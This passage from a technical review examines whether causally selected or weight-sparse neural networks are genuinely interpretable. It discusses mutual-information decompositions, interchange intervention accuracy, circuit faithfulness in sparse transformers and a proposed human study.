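I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − ½ I(Φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(Φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

I is mutual information, Φ stands for the features the model has learned, and E is the domain. Three of the terms matter most here:

- **Conditional informativeness**, I(Φ; Y | E), is what the features reveal about the target within a domain.
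- **Feature shift**, I(Φ; E), is what they reveal about which domain an example comes from.
- **Concept shift**, I(Y; E | Φ), measures how much the target's relation to the features differs between domains.

A term with a plus sign helps when it rises, and a term with a minus sign helps when it falls.

Reddy and colleagues then compare Nastl and Hardt's causal, arguably causal and full feature sets. They pair each set with every larger one and examine each pair in both the training and the new domains, which makes six comparisons per dataset. A term's sign consistency is the share of comparisons in which it changes in the helpful direction from the smaller set to the larger, averaged over the datasets. They describe this measure as counting changes that accompany gains in accuracy, but their formula doesn't include accuracy.

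The table gives the results from Reddy and colleagues' conference slides. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training domain, and V-REx is a version of REx.

| Method | Conditional informativeness | Concept shift | Feature shift | New-domain accuracy: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
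| Group DRO | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The causal features again gave the lowest accuracy, but for three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set in the new domain. These results are averaged over five random settings per method, so careful tuning might change the order.

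Conditional informativeness should score high even if the added features are spurious, because a larger set of inputs always carries at least as much information about the target within a domain. The same reasoning implies that feature shift should not fall, yet it rose in only 19% to 36% of the comparisons. Either the learned features behave differently from the raw inputs, or the estimates are poor.

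Reddy and colleagues report concept shift of about 2 for the raw inputs in seven of eight datasets. This is a clear sign of poor estimates, because concept shift can't exceed the entropy of the target, which is at most 1 bit for an outcome with two values. They used the same software to estimate the terms behind sign consistency. A constant error would cancel when they compare two feature sets, but the error may not be constant.

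They suggest their breakdown can show whether a model relies on general patterns or on quirks of a domain. But even with perfect estimates, the breakdown would not identify which inputs the model uses or what it does with them, so high sign consistency is not evidence for any of the three claims about interpretability.

### Swapping values inside the network

Faithfulness needs a test that looks inside the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use interchange interventions. The explanation must take the form of a causal model of the computation, such as a short program, and the researcher must state which units stand for which variable in it. The test then has four steps:

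1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the values of the units that stand for a variable V.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite those units with the recorded values.
3. Give V its source value in the causal model too, and run the model on the base.
4. Check whether the network and the causal model give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that pass. If every swap passes, the network uses those units the way the causal model uses V.

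A tiny network shows why correct answers are not enough. It has two inputs, a and b, which are 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

h1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, h2 = 0.05a + 0.5b,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. When both inputs are 1 the sum is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right. The proposed explanation is that h1 stands for a and h2 for b.

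With the base a = 0, b = 1 and the source a = 1, b = 0, swapping in the source's value of a makes both variables 1 in the causal model, which outputs "true". In the network, the same swap changes h1 to 0.45 and leaves h2 at 0.5. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs times two units) fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. The explanation predicts every output but is not quite faithful, because each unit also carries a little information about the other input, and the network's output depends on it.

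No real input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.5, so the failure doesn't matter to people who only want to predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs. It does matter if they want to know what each unit does, for example to change one without disturbing the other.

Geiger and colleagues also train networks on such swaps, using the causal model's output as the correct answer. In the example, all 32 swaps passed after one training step, and the network's answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same.

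#### Training on swaps or fixing the wiring

A designer could instead fix the wiring in advance by removing the two connections with weight 0.05. The sum for a = b = 1 would then be only 0.95, so the network would need retraining. Once it answered all four inputs correctly, every swap would pass, because h1 would depend only on a and h2 only on b, and any swap would therefore produce a state that an ordinary input also produces. Wiring a network to match a causal graph can thus guarantee faithfulness if each variable has its own separate path and the network is right for every combination of inputs.

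CINN does not provide this guarantee, because its variables share hidden layers. It trains the network to predict named intermediate variables, and Geiger and colleagues tested a similar approach. Their task used a square of four handwritten digits in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test used those missing cases:

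| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting the intermediate variables | 0% | 20.5% |
| Extra examples made by swapping images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Training units to predict a variable thus did not help the rest of the network use them correctly. Interchange training depended for its success on swaps between positions, such as moving the internal values for a digit at the top right to the bottom left. Without these swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. The causal model probably helped by supplying correct answers for combinations missing from the training data, as the result with extra examples also suggests.

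The difference between behaviour and faithfulness is clearer in a language task, where networks had to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A network trained with extra examples answered perfectly, but its interchange accuracy was very low. With interchange training, both scores were close to 100%. The low score doesn't prove that the first network lacked the intermediate variable, since it might have stored that variable in units the researchers did not test.

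Interchange accuracy also does not measure whether the causal model matches the world. A network trained to follow a causal model in which yellow fingers cause lung cancer could pass every swap. The method needs a correct causal model to start with. Geiger and colleagues wrote theirs for artificial tasks with known rules, but a climate or hospital modeller would have to estimate one from data.

### Small circuits without causal selection

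If sparse networks are easier to understand whichever connections they lose, causal selection explains little of why a causally wired network is easy to understand. A study of language models is a useful control because it made networks sparse without estimating what causes what in the data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

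They then looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that perform a particular task. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

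In a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser worsened its predictions. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Measuring circuit size by counting connections favours sparse models, because their units have fewer connections to begin with. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted units instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits in two of three tasks. In the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

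Drori also found that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent the network. He searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn such a rule. In some circuits for sensible tasks, units meant something different from what they meant in the full model. He also repeated the search 100 times for one task and tested the circuits on a new kind of sentence. The full model got 81% of these sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong.

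Drori blames the method used to find circuits rather than sparse training. The search keeps whatever units give the right answer when the rest are switched off, even if the full model gets its answer differently. Drori set the other units to zero, and he thinks freezing them at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits.

Pruning an already trained network may not simplify how it makes decisions. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer and retrained it. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes of image did not shrink. They contained 15.0% of the units in the dense network and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned ones. The circuits Zhang compared matched their own networks' decisions equally well, which removes one source of bias. Gao and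 colleagues may have got a different result because they trained with sparse weights throughout, made their networks much sparser, or used a different kind of task.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested explanations of single weights. They removed a weight, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. They also checked each rule on new text.

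In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a short, reliable rule for when the weight matters. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore made weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked. The successful rules also don't describe what a weight contributes.

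### Whether people can predict, debug or correct the network

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its mistakes. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines how many brackets are needed to close a list in Python. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, so that the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with too many. Both predictions held for the full model, and the long list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

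This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit or a plausible map, because the predictions could have failed. But the researchers who made them had also built the model, and had spent about a day on each circuit they studied. The result doesn't show that other users could make such predictions, or that the approach would work for more complicated behaviour.

Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt at changing a dense model's behaviour. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect.

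The papers on the fuzzy cognitive map, the causal climate networks and CINN evaluate their networks mainly by accuracy, stability or agreement with known causes. Those results don't show whether causally selected networks are easier for people to predict, debug or correct. The study in which annotators examined image classifiers with a sparse final layer came closer to testing this, but its connections were chosen by an ordinary sparsity penalty rather than causal analysis.

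A direct test would give one group of people a causally selected network and another group a network with the same number of inputs chosen by the lasso. Both groups would predict the output after a change to one input, then try to find and repair a fault the researchers had planted. Some of the changes should produce combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, such as A = 1 and B = 2 in the example above, because networks whose outputs match on all the training data can still differ on these combinations.
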